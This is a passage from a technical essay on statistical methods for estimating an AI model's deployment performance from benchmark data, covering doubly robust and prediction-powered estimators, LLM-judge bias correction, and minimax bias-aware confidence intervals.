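| 0.82 / 0.82 (wrong) | 0.625 / 2.5 (right) | 0.82 | −0.12 | 0.70 |
| 0.82 / 0.82 (wrong) | 0.75 / 2.0 (wrong) | 0.82 | −0.08 | 0.74 |

To see why one right component is enough, treat $\hat m$ and $\hat w$ as fixed functions, fitted on separate data. The first term of the estimator has expected value $\mathbb{E}_Q[\hat m]$ and the correction has expected value $\mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,(m - \hat m)]$. Subtract the true score $\mathbb{E}_Q[m]$, and use the true density ratio to turn the averages over Q into averages over P:

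$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_P[\hat w\,(m - \hat m)] - \mathbb{E}_P[w\,(m - \hat m)] = \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[(\hat w - w)(m - \hat m)\bigr] .$$

The bias is an average of products of the error in the weights and the error in the regression, so it is zero if either the weights or the regression is right. As long as the errors stay bounded, the estimator is also consistent (it converges to the true score as the data grow) if either component converges to its true value. In the last row of the table, the formula gives $0.8 \times 0.125 \times 0.08 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.32 = 0.04$, which is the gap between 0.74 and 0.70.

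A valid confidence interval requires the bias to be small compared with the standard error, which shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. Consistency alone does not guarantee this, but it is enough for the errors in the weights and the regression each to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 items, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01, so two fairly rough fits can still produce a precise estimate. Analysts can therefore use flexible machine-learning models for both parts. They fit the models on one portion of the data and compute the correction on another, then swap the portions and average the results. This procedure, called cross-fitting, is needed because the residuals otherwise look smaller than they are.

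The correction still suffers from poor overlap. On the benchmark with 1% hard items, half of the correction comes from ten residuals, each with a weight of 50. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment, the doubly robust method ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for a regression estimate based on fresh answers. They had expected the doubly robust method to do better, and they attribute the result to noise from the weights.

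### When some outcomes are missing

Benchmark results can have gaps of their own. Graders may skip long answers, and a hospital learns a patient's test result only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston study this problem, known as selective labels, together with covariate shift. Let $d_i$ be 1 if item i has a grade and 0 otherwise, and let e(x) be the probability that a benchmark item with features x gets a grade. Written for scores, their estimator is

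$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat m(x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat w(x_i)\,\frac{d_i}{\hat e(x_i)}\,\bigl(s_i - \hat m(x_i)\bigr) .$$

Suppose graders score every routine item in the example but skip half of the hard ones at random. Each of the 100 graded hard items then needs a weight of 2.5/0.5 = 5, and the estimate remains 0.70. If an evaluator kept the weights at 0.625 and 2.5 and rescaled them to average one over the graded items, the estimate would be 0.77.

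The method requires that, among items with the same features x, whether an item is graded is unrelated to its outcome. User ratings break this condition if users rate failures more often than successes with the same features, and no weighting by x can correct for this.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States. They trained a predictor on 1,095 patients from one hospital and estimated its average error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patient records but simulated outcomes, so they could compute the true error on samples of 1,829, 2,120 and 1,049 patients. About 30% of the first hospital's patients had a label. Ulichney and Coston made labels increasingly scarce among the oldest patients, who had the highest simulated risk, over eight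 settings with 20 runs each.

Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overstated the error, increasingly so as the labelling became more selective. The estimator's advantage was less clear in root-mean-square error. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well at one hospital, correcting only for missing labels did about as well at another, and the results at the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

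They then used real laboratory outcomes. For a marker of cardiac stress, the estimates that ignored covariate shift were well below theirs at two of the hospitals. So the choice of method matters in practice, but we can't tell which estimate was right, because nobody knows what the tests that doctors didn't order would have shown. In separate simulations, every method they tried became more biased as the conditional shift grew.

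### Correcting cheap grades with trusted ones

Many evaluators let a language model grade the answers and use human graders only for a small sample. The automatic grader, often called an LLM judge, can score every logged deployment answer, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses the human grades to estimate those mistakes and subtract them. If f is the judge's grade and s the human one, the estimate that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give for an average is

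$$\hat\theta_{pp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (f_i - s_i) .$$

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 deployment answers. Human graders check a random 400 and find that the judge passed 40 wrong answers and failed 8 right ones. The judge is therefore too generous by 32/400 = 0.08, and the corrected score is 0.70. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1136}{400} + \frac{0.1716}{10{,}000}} = 0.017 ,$$

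where the numerators are the variances of $f - s$ and of f. The 400 human grades alone would give 0.023, and matching 0.017 without the judge would take about 700 of them. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 0.78 with a 95% interval only 0.016 wide, nowhere near the truth. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that when the judge's bias was substantial, such uncorrected intervals never contained the true value.

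A bad judge can make the estimate worse than one based on human grades alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gain depends on how closely the predictions follow the outcomes. If the judge tossed a coin for each answer, the standard error in the example would rise to 0.034. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor estimated from the data. The factor shrinks towards zero when the judge is useless.

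Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI's formula for estimating an average is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976. It is also the doubly robust estimator with the judge in place of the regression and every weight equal to one. When the human-graded answers are a random sample of deployment answers, those weights are correct, so the method is valid with any judge.

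The correction may not carry over to another AI model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing one set of human grades across models can distort the models' scores, and can distort comparisons between models even more. Landesberg and Narayan's correction, learned on one configuration, worked for three others but gave a deliberately unhelpful one a score that was 0.31 too high.

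### Human grades from the benchmark, automatic grades from deployment

The weights are no longer one if the human grades come from the benchmark. Suppose the judge is too generous by 0.02 on routine inputs and by 0.14 on hard ones, so that it overstates scores by an average of 0.044 on the benchmark and 0.08 in deployment. Subtracting 0.044 from the judge's score of 0.78 gives 0.736, which is too high. Weighting the routine benchmark items by 0.625 and the hard ones by 2.5 gives the correct adjustment of 0.08 and a score of 0.70.

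Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, work out this extension for a wide class of statistics. They distinguish three target populations: the one the graded data came from, the one the ungraded data came from, and the two combined. The company wants an estimate for the second. For that target, the method weights each graded item by the odds that an item with its features is ungraded, which are proportional to the density ratio. It also includes a factor like the one in PPI++, so that in large samples the automatic grades never make the estimate less precise than the weighted human grades alone.

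In their simulations of covariate shift, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the test was easy. Each of the 2,500 simulated datasets had 50,000 observations, the target was the combined population, and the simulations used the true labelling probabilities, which lay between 0.2 and 0.8. With probabilities in that range, the largest odds weight is at most 16 times the smallest, compared with 99 times on the benchmark with 1% hard items.

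Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried a harder setting, with text inputs and estimated weights. They estimated the average rating that a target group of people would give a chatbot's answers, using ratings from a different group, some of whom dropped out. They also used predictions from a language model that was told to rate the answers as a person of a given age or background would. One dataset was fully synthetic, PRISM had real conversations with ratings generated by a language model, and DICES had real human ratings of harmfulness. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true average over a range of simulated conditions.

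| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weighting alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Regression alone | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| PPI++ without shift correction | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Doubly robust, weights built from two models | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

On PRISM, weighting alone missed the true average by 25 points on a 100-point scale, while the plain average missed it by 1.3. So badly estimated weights can cause much more error than the shift they are meant to correct.

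The two doubly robust versions differ only in how they obtain the weights. The weaker one estimates a density ratio and a completion probability separately and divides the ratio by the probability, which magnifies errors when the probability is small. The stronger one estimates the weight function β by minimizing the average of β² over the rated data minus twice the average of β over the target data. For hard inputs in the running example, with no dropouts, this means minimizing $0.2\beta^2 - 2 \times 0.5\beta$, which gives β = 2.5. Even the stronger version fell short of 95% on DICES.

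### When the weights and the regression are both wrong

The confidence intervals for all these methods account only for sampling noise, on the assumption that the remaining bias is negligible. In the last row of the doubly robust table, where both components were wrong, the estimate was 0.74 with a standard error of about 0.016. The 95% interval is 0.71 to 0.77, which excludes the true score of 0.70. A larger benchmark would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

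The evaluator can't calculate the size of the bias from the product formula, because the formula contains the true m(x) and the true density ratio, which are unknown. Checking the fit on benchmark data helps little where the benchmark has few items, which is where the weights are largest. Double robustness removes the bias if the estimate of either m(x) or the density ratio is correct, but it doesn't limit the error if both are wrong.

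To get a limit, the evaluator must assume something about how far m(x) can differ from what the benchmark shows. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, assume that the unknown function is smooth. They prove that, for the hardest functions and benchmark distributions their assumptions allow, the expected error of any estimator grows at least in proportion to the largest density ratio. That ratio is 2.5 in the original example and 50 when hard items are 1% of the benchmark. When both distributions are known, a regression with a weighted correction matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

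Their result describes how the error scales when function values are observed without noise, but it leaves the constants unspecified, so an evaluator can't calculate an error bar from it. To get an error bar, the evaluator has to set a numerical limit on how quickly m(x) can change between similar inputs. The evaluator can then choose weights that keep the worst-case bias (the largest bias consistent with that limit) small, and include that bias in the interval.

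## Minimax linear estimation when scores vary smoothly

Suppose a benchmark has 600 right-or-wrong items, and the evaluator has a difficulty rating for each. The ratings are evenly spaced from 0 to 0.6, about 0.001 apart, but the company's requests all have a difficulty of 0.8. No benchmark item is that hard, so importance weighting cannot make the benchmark match the requests.

The evaluator can still learn something if the expected score m(x) cannot change too quickly with difficulty. Let C be the most it can change per unit:

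$$|m(x) - m(x')| \le C\,|x - x'| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz. With C = 1, the score at difficulty 0.8 lies within 0.2 of the score at 0.6. The adversary may pick any score function that satisfies the limit.

### Worst-case bias and variance

A linear estimator is a weighted sum of the item scores,

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^n k_i s_i ,$$

with weights that depend on the inputs but not on the scores. The benchmark average, the importance-weighted average and a prediction from a least-squares line all have this form. (Semilinear estimators, which suit an adversary who picks the item values directly, also let the weights depend on which items the selection process happened to choose.) If M is the set of allowed score functions and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item i's score, the worst-case bias and the variance are

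$$B(k) = \sup_{m \in M} \left| \sum_i k_i\, m(x_i) - \theta_Q \right|, \qquad V(k) = \sum_i k_i^2 \sigma_i^2 .$$

The variance of a right-or-wrong score is at most 0.25, so the evaluator can use that bound for every item. The minimax linear weights minimize $B(k)^2 + V(k)$. They must sum to one because otherwise adding a constant to every score would change the bias, and the Lipschitz limit does not restrict that constant.

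The simplest candidates are plain averages of the hardest j items. The items' average distance from the target is 0.2 + j/2,000, which is also the worst-case bias when C = 1.

| Hardest items averaged | Worst-case bias | Standard error | Worst-case root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.205 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| 34 | 0.217 | 0.086 | 0.233 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| 600 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.500 |

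The best of these windows uses 34 of the 600 items. The ordinary benchmark average has by far the largest possible error, even though its standard error is by far the smallest.

### Deriving the best weights

Equal weights are not quite optimal. For each score function the bias is linear in the weights, so B(k) is a maximum of absolute values of linear functions and is therefore convex. The variance is also convex, so the minimization is a convex problem, and standard software can find the global minimum.

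In the example it can be solved by hand. Let $d_i = 0.8 - x_i$ be the distance from item i to the target. If the weights are non-negative, the adversary does most damage by letting the score change at the full rate all the way, so $B = C\sum_i k_i d_i$. At the minimum, with μ as the multiplier that keeps the weights summing to one, every item with a positive weight satisfies

$$2CB\,d_i + 2\sigma^2 k_i = \mu, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k_i = \frac{CB}{\sigma^2}\,(h - d_i) .$$

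The weights decrease linearly with distance from the target and reach zero at a cutoff h. Here h is about 0.248, so the 48 hardest items get some weight. The worst-case bias is 0.216 and the standard error is 0.083. These weights lower the worst-case root-mean-square error only from 0.233 to 0.232, so a plain average does almost as well by that measure.

Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, obtain the same triangular shape when they estimate a jump in a regression function at a cutoff. Their 2017 paper, *Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness*, extends the calculation to many features. The adversary then searches over functions of many variables, but they show that the size of the problem depends only on the number of data points. Their own application took a few minutes or less on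 a laptop. As C grows, distant items become less useful, and for a large enough C the best estimator uses only the nearest match for each target point.

When deployment covers a range of inputs instead of a single difficulty, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the worst-case bias is C times the optimal transport distance between the weighted benchmark items and the deployment distribution. The optimal transport distance is the smallest average distance that weight must move to turn one distribution into the other.

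The same trade-off determines how far to shrink a large importance weight. On the benchmark with 990 routine items and 10 hard ones, each hard item had a weight of 50, and the standard error was 0.079. If the score can differ by at most 0.40 between the two kinds of item, the minimax weight is about 43. The bias can then be as large as 0.027, but the standard error falls to 0.069, and the worst-case root-mean-square error is 0.074. Capping the weights at 10, as in the earlier example, shifted the estimate by 0.13.

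### Why more items of the same kind do not help

Two score functions can agree at every difficulty up to 0.6, where both equal 0.60, and then diverge, with one rising to 0.80 at the target and the other falling to 0.40. Both obey the limit with C = 1. The benchmark results have the same distribution under either function, so any estimator, linear or not, has the same expected value under both. Its average error must therefore be at least 0.20 under at least one of them, however large the benchmark is.

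Adding 59,400 items at the existing difficulties would therefore lower the worst-case root-mean-square error only from 0.233 to 0.204, using the best equal-weight window. Adding 100 items between difficulties 0.6 and 0.7 would lower it to 0.143. Grading 50 items at difficulty 0.8 would do better than either and would require no extrapolation.

### Donoho's modulus of continuity

In 1994 the statistician David Donoho showed how to read the whole trade-off between bias and variance from one function, the modulus of continuity. If every item has noise variance $\sigma^2$, it is

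$$\omega(\delta) = \sup\Bigl\{\theta_Q(g) - \theta_Q(f) \;:\; f, g \in M,\ \sum_i \frac{(g(x_i) - f(x_i))^2}{\sigma^2} \le \delta^2 \Bigr\} .$$

Here f and g are two possible score functions, and δ measures how easily the benchmark results could tell them apart. So ω(δ) is the largest disagreement about the deployment score between two functions that are at most δ apart on the benchmark. For the example,

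$$\omega(\delta) \approx 0.4 + 0.1145\,\delta^{2/3} .$$

At δ = 0 the disagreement is already 0.4. The bias is half of that, 0.20, and no benchmark at these difficulties can remove it.

Each δ also corresponds to one estimator on the frontier between bias and variance. Armstrong and Kolesár give its worst-case bias and standard deviation as

$$B = \tfrac12\bigl(\omega(\delta) - \delta\,\omega'(\delta)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{sd} = \omega'(\delta),$$

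with δ in units of the noise, as here. A small δ gives an estimator that stays close to the edge of the data, and a larger δ gives one that averages over more items. Setting δ to 0.77 returns the triangular weights above, with their bias of 0.216 and standard error of 0.083. At that value the two hardest-to-separate functions differ by about 0.50 at the target, yet the best possible test between them, given equal odds beforehand and normal noise, would pick the wrong one 35% of the time.

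Donoho's theory assumes normal noise with a known variance, which right-or-wrong scores do not have. Armstrong and Kolesár show that versions with an estimated variance are valid in large samples, provided no single item gets too much of the weight. Under the normal model, the best linear estimators are optimal or nearly optimal among all estimators, so using only weighted sums loses little accuracy.

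### An interval that widens for bias

A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. That is too short if the estimate may be off-centre. The bias-aware interval is

$$T \pm \mathrm{cv}_{0.05}\!\left(\frac{B}{\mathrm{se}}\right) \times \mathrm{se},$$

where $\mathrm{cv}_{0.05}(t)$ is the value that the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance one stays below 95% of the time. At t = 0 it is 1.96. For the 34-item window, t is 0.217/0.086, or about 2.5, and the critical value is 4.18. The interval extends 0.36 on each side instead of 0.17. Simply adding the bias to the usual margin would give 0.385, which is wider than necessary because the bias cannot point in both directions at once.

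To get the shortest interval, the evaluator should average about 88 items. The margin is then 0.33, compared with 0.36 for the window with the smallest squared error. In Armstrong and Kolesár's election data the two windows are nearly the same. They differ more here because the gap adds a fixed 0.20 to the bias, and any further bias adds more to the squared error when the bias is already large.

The formula works for any linear estimator, so an evaluator can use it to audit an existing method. A critical value near 1.96 means the possible bias hardly matters under the stated C. As the benchmark grows without covering the gap, the margin of the best interval shrinks towards a limit of 0.20.

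### Limiting the worst case to the inputs that need it

In most deployments, not every request lies outside the benchmark. Suppose 90% of requests are spread over difficulties 0 to 0.6 in the same way as the benchmark, and 10% have difficulty 0.8. The evaluator can use an ordinary interval for the first group and a bias-aware one for the second. If each interval is at the 97.5% level, both hold with at least 95% probability. Weighted by the groups' shares, their margins are 0.041 and 0.035. The combined margin of 0.076 is small enough to be useful, even though the score on the hard requests remains very uncertain.

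Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) develop this idea for treatment effects in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*. Overlap fails when some kinds of people almost always or almost never receive the treatment, and analysts often drop ("trim") such people. Ma and colleagues keep the standard method for everyone else and use the minimax interval to bound what the dropped group could contribute. They argue that a worst-case analysis of the whole population, as in Armstrong and Kolesár's work, gives needlessly wide intervals where the data are good.

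They tested the method on 539 people from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed workers a bonus for finding a job. Random assignment gave them a trustworthy estimate of the effect. They then selectively discarded records to imitate an observational study with poor overlap. As overlap worsened, the trimmed estimator's intervals covered the true effect less often. The minimax interval for the dropped group covered that group's effect in all 100 runs at each setting, so it was wider than a 95% guarantee requires. The combined interval kept valid coverage for the whole population and was considerably narrower than the interval from a full worst-case analysis.

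The length of a minimax interval depends on the inputs and the noise level but not on the scores, so an evaluator can compute it before any grading. Ma and colleagues used this to compare two plans for collecting data in a simulation with one feature. One plan filled a gap in the middle of the range, between existing data points, and the other filled gaps at the two ends. The plans looked nearly alike when compared by propensity scores, a standard measure of overlap, but the minimax calculation favoured the ends at all four values of C they tried. The trimmed estimator's interval covered the truth 90% of the time after collecting at the ends, compared with 5% after collecting in the middle. For a benchmark, this is a reason to write items harder than any existing ones before filling gaps between them.

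### When the worst-case bias fades with more data

In some settings, C stops mattering as the sample grows. Kong (2025), in *On the Asymptotics of the Minimax Linear Estimator*, gives conditions under which the worst-case bias shrinks faster than the standard error. The minimax weights then approach the ideal weights for the target, which in score estimation are the density ratio, and an ordinary interval of ±1.96 standard errors is enough. The conditions require that the ideal weights be reasonably smooth and that the class of score functions not be too rich. A Lipschitz class meets the second condition with one continuous feature but not with two or more.

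Kong's simulations show how much the number of features matters. They estimate a treatment effect with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and each row is an average over 500 repetitions.

| Features | Sample size | Worst-case bias, C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | Actual root-mean-square error, C = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 500 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.048 |
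| 3 | 100 | 0.272 | 0.541 | 0.811 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 500 | 0.152 | 0.303 | 0.455 | 0.061 |

With three features and 500 observations, the largest possible bias at C = 2 is five times the error that actually occurred. The simulated functions were gentle sine curves, far from the worst case. An analyst who knew this could use a much shorter interval, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the data.

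The same thing happened with real data from a job-training experiment with 326 participants. When age was the only feature, the worst-case bias was negligible at every C that Kong tried. It became large and sensitive to C when Kong added education, race, sex and past earnings. The features that an evaluator records to keep m(x) stable therefore also increase the worst-case bias, because they leave each deployment input further from its nearest benchmark neighbours.

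Kong's result does not help in the difficulty example, even though that example has only one feature. The ideal weights do not exist where the benchmark has no items, and the bias stays at 0.20 or more.

### Why the benchmark cannot supply C

The benchmark scores may seem to provide an estimate of C. For example, if they fall steadily from 0.90 at difficulty 0 to 0.60 at difficulty 0.6, they fall by 0.5 per unit of difficulty, which would suggest setting C to 0.5.

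The results give a lower limit on C. Scores average 0.825 on the easier half of the items and 0.675 on the harder half, and the two halves are 0.3 apart in difficulty. Allowing for sampling noise, C is at least 0.31 with 95% confidence. But the results give no upper limit, because the benchmark has no items with difficulty between 0.6 and 0.8.

The difficulty remains even when the items surround the target, because a function can have bumps too small or too narrow to detect from the noisy scores. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that any procedure that shortens the interval when the data look smooth must either gain very little or fail to cover the truth for some function that the original limit allows. For the mean at a single point under a Lipschitz limit, they calculate that the minimax interval is 95.6% efficient in large samples when the true function is completely flat, so even a procedure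 built for flat functions could shorten it by only about 4%.

Their proof requires a class of functions that is convex and symmetric, where symmetric means that the class contains the negative of every function in it. Assuming that scores never rise with difficulty breaks the symmetry and implies that the score at 0.8 is between 0 and 0.20 below the score at 0.6. Subtracting 0.10 from the edge score then halves the worst-case bias, from 0.20 to 0.10. For many kinds of difficulty, this assumption seems to me easier to justify than a precise value of C, though a rating based on what people find hard may not order items the same way for a model.

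### Reporting the score as a function of C

Since C has to come from outside the benchmark, Armstrong and Kolesár recommend reporting intervals for a range of values of C. In the example, the 34 hardest items average about 0.61. The table uses that estimate throughout and varies only C, and its intervals are cut off at 1.

| Largest change per unit of difficulty | 95% interval for the score at difficulty 0.8 |
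|---|---|
| No allowance for bias | 0.44 to 0.78 |
| C = 0.5 | 0.36 to 0.86 |
| C = 1 | 0.25 to 0.97 |
| C = 2 | 0.03 to 1.00 |

If a decision depends on a threshold, the evaluator can find the C at which the conclusion fails. Suppose the company needs a score of at least 0.30. A one-sided 95% lower limit is $0.61 - 0.141 - 0.217\,C$, which stays above 0.30 as long as C is below 0.78. The company can go ahead if it believes that the score falls toward the hard requests no more than about one and a half times as fast as it did within the benchmark. People who know the task can debate whether that is plausible. Ma and colleagues find a critical value in the same way, and compare it with the slopes of a fitted regression where overlap is good.

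Subject knowledge can sometimes narrow the range. Armstrong and Kolesár analysed 6,558 elections to the US House of Representatives to estimate how much winning a close race raises a party's vote share next time. Their C limits how far the relation between successive results can bend away from a straight line. To express C in terms of prediction error, they calculated that at C = 0.05, knowing the true curve could reduce a forecast's squared error by up to 71.5% after a 20-point victory. If so large an improvement seems implausible, 0.05 is a cautious choice. The choice of C had little effect on the estimate itself, which stayed between 5.8 and 7.4 percentage points for every C from 0.005 to 0.1.

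### Extending the trend

An evaluator who sees scores fall steadily from 0.90 to 0.60 might prefer to extend the line, which gives 0.50 at difficulty 0.8. This is also a linear estimator, but it gives negative weights to the 240 items with difficulty below 0.24. Higher scores on these easy items make the line steeper and reduce the predicted score on the hard requests.

If the true relation is a straight line, the prediction is unbiased and its standard error is at most 0.062, better than the 34-item window. If the evaluator assumes only C = 1, the prediction's worst-case bias is 0.51. The choice between the prediction and the window depends on whether the evaluator believes the relation is linear, which can be checked on the benchmark only up to 0.6.

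Arbour, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference*, move between the two by adding a penalty on negative weights to the usual trade-off between imbalance and variance. With no penalty the estimator behaves like a linear regression, and with a very large one all the weights are non-negative. In a simulation with ten observations and a target outside their range, any penalty increased the error when the true relationship was linear, but a moderate penalty gave the lowest error when it was curved.

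They recommend computing the estimate over the whole range of penalties. In a trial comparing two treatments for opioid addiction, they estimated the difference between the treatments for Hispanic women with a history of amphetamine and benzodiazepine use, whom the trial under-represented. The estimate moved towards zero as the penalty grew, and it changed sign under some settings. A reader who saw only the regression estimate would not know that its sign came from extrapolation.

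### What smoothness means for prompts

"Smooth in difficulty" arguably has no clear meaning for prompts, because adding the word "not" or changing one digit can turn an item that the model solves into one that it fails. C also depends on the scale of the difficulty ratings, so halving every rating doubles C. Ma and colleagues used a constant of 14 in their one-feature simulation and 0.32 in the Pennsylvania data, which had 60 features, but neither value would help anyone choose C for a benchmark.

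The limit applies to m(x), the average score over all items with features x, and not to individual prompts, which weakens the point about single words. If half the items at some difficulty contain a trap, the scores there vary a lot, but their average can still change slowly from one difficulty to the next. The variance term accounts for the jumps between items. Conditional shift does cause problems, for example when the share of items with traps changes at a given difficulty.

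In practice, we can answer the objection about scale by choosing a scale that has a meaning. Suppose an item's difficulty is the share of a fixed panel of other models that fail it. Then C = 1 means that the model's average score changes no faster than the panel's. Someone could dispute this claim with evidence, such as results from similar models that have already attempted the harder items.

Arbour and colleagues note that for prompts without a natural difficulty rating, the features can be a language model's last-layer embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent a text. Distances between embeddings are easy to compute, but embeddings have many dimensions, and the worst-case bias shrinks slowly in high dimensions. Two prompts can also have similar embeddings because they share a topic, even though one is much harder.

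An evaluator can test a feature space by hiding part of the benchmark. In the example, the evaluator could hide the items above difficulty 0.4, predict the scores on the hardest 34 from the 34 just below 0.4, and check whether the two groups' scores differ by more than C allows. The groups are 0.20 apart, the same as the real gap. Repeating the test with other features would show which of them require an implausibly large C. However, the test is not very sensitive. With 34 items in each group and C = 1, it would usually miss a fall of 0.30, which is 1.5 times the largest fall that C allows.

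It also cannot detect changes in the score outside the range of the data. Suppose difficulty is the length of a document, and the model's software truncates documents longer than 0.7 on the scale without warning. Every test on shorter documents would pass, but the score at 0.8 could still be close to zero.

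## Estimating when only the data collection process is known

Assuming a limit on how fast m(x) can change is hard to justify when an unannounced cutoff can send the score to zero. Chen and colleagues do not make this assumption, because their adversary picks the item values directly and the evaluator relies on knowing how the items were selected.

The population is a fixed list of n items, each with a value $y_i$ between −1 and 1. A score s between 0 and 1 converts to $y = 2s - 1$, so a failure counts as −1 and a success as 1. A known process D draws two sets of items together, the sample A and the target B. The evaluator sees which items are in each set and the values in A, and must estimate the average value over B. The target can be the whole list or a set that depends on the sample, such as the requests that arrive after the sampled ones.

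An adversary who knows D and the estimator T picks the values, but has to do so before the draw. The worst-case expected error is

$$\max_{y \in [-1,1]^n}\; \mathbb{E}_{(A,B)\sim D}\Bigl[\Bigl(T(y_A, A, B) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B} y_j\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This is Wald's worst-case risk, with one state for each possible list of values. The expectation is over the draws, so the risk can be small even if an occasional draw gives a bad estimate.

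Chen and colleagues mostly study semilinear estimators, which have the form $T = \sum_{i \in A} k_i(A,B)\,y_i$. The weights $k_i$ can depend in any way on which items are in A and B, but not on the values $y_i$. The sample average and inverse weighting both have this form.

### Two items and one grade

In a list of two items, D picks one at random for grading, and the target is the average of both values. The evaluator multiplies the observed value by some number c. If both values are 1, the target is 1 and the squared error is $(1-c)^2$. If one is 1 and the other −1, the target is 0 and the squared error is $c^2$. The worst-case error is the larger of these two, since no other values give a larger one. Reporting the observed value unchanged (c = 1) has a worst-case error of 1, while halving it gives 0.25.

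No estimator, even outside the semilinear class, has a worst-case expected squared error below 0.25. If the adversary sets each value by a separate coin toss, the ungraded item shifts the target up or down by 0.5, and the graded item provides no information about the direction.

On the usual scale from 0 to 1, halving y moves the score halfway to 0.5. The evaluator reports 0.75 after a success and 0.25 after a failure. After a success the true average is either 1 or 0.5, so 0.75 is always off by exactly 0.25. Reporting 1 would be off by 0 or by 0.5. (Squared errors on this scale are a quarter of those on the scale from −1 to 1.)

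The pull toward 0.5 comes from the bounds. They restrict the overall level of the scores, which a smoothness limit did not, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. Letting them sum to less than one can reduce variance at the expense of some bias. The pull weakens as the sample grows. For a simple random sample of 1,000 items from 10,000, the best multiplier is 0.97, which turns an observed 0.90 into 0.888 and lowers the largest typical error only from 0.0150 to 0.0146.

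An evaluator has to recode the scores before using such weights, because applying them directly to scores between 0 and 1 would pull the estimate toward 0.

### Why the exact worst case is hard to compute

For a fixed semilinear estimator, the error in any one draw is a weighted sum of the item values. The coefficient $e_i$ of item i is its weight in the estimate minus its weight in the target average. Squaring the error and averaging over the draws gives

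$$\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, y_i y_j, \qquad H = \mathbb{E}_D[e e^{\top}] .$$

This expression is convex in the values, so the adversary can maximize it using only the values −1 and 1. With 50 items, that still leaves about $10^{15}$ lists of values to check.

There is probably no fast general method for finding the worst case exactly. Suppose the items are points in a network. D picks a link at random and grades the item at one end, and the evaluator uses that value as the estimate for the item at the other end. The squared error is 4 if the two values differ and 0 if they agree. The adversary therefore maximizes the expected error by splitting the items into two groups with as many links as possible between them. This problem, called MAX-CUT, is NP-hard, meaning that a fast exact method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the large class NP.

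Settling for an approximation helps only up to a point. Briët, Regev and Saket (2014), in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem*, proved a result which implies that approximating the maximum of such an expression to within any factor below π/2 is also NP-hard. (They state it for a norm, with the factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, and the expression here is the square of that norm.)

### The semidefinite program

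A fast method achieves the factor π/2. It replaces each value of −1 or 1 by a vector $u_i$ of length one, and each product $y_i y_j$ by the dot product $G_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$. The original values correspond to vectors that all lie on one line, so the new maximum is at least as large as the old one. The possible matrices G are exactly the positive semidefinite matrices (those for which $z^{\top} G z$ is never negative) with ones on the diagonal. These matrices form a convex set, and the quantity to maximize, $\sum_{i,j} H_{ij} G_{ij}$, is linear in G, so standard software for semidefinite programs can solve the problem.

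To see how far the maximum can rise, take the best vectors and cut the space with a random plane through the origin. Set $y_i$ to 1 for the vectors on one side and −1 for those on the other. Two vectors at an angle θ fall on the same side with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y_i y_j] = 1 - \frac{2\theta_{ij}}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(G_{ij}) .$$

The series $\arcsin t = t + t^3/6 + \dots$ has no negative coefficients. Raising every entry of a positive semidefinite matrix to the same whole power leaves it positive semidefinite, and summing its entries against those of H then gives a number that is at least zero. The terms after the first can therefore only add to the total, and

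$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,y_i y_j\Bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,G_{ij} .$$

At least one list of real values does as well as this average, so the program's answer lies between the true worst case and π/2 (about 1.57) times it. Because the answer is never too low, an evaluator can safely report it as a guarantee. Its square root overstates the worst-case root-mean-square error by at most about 25%.

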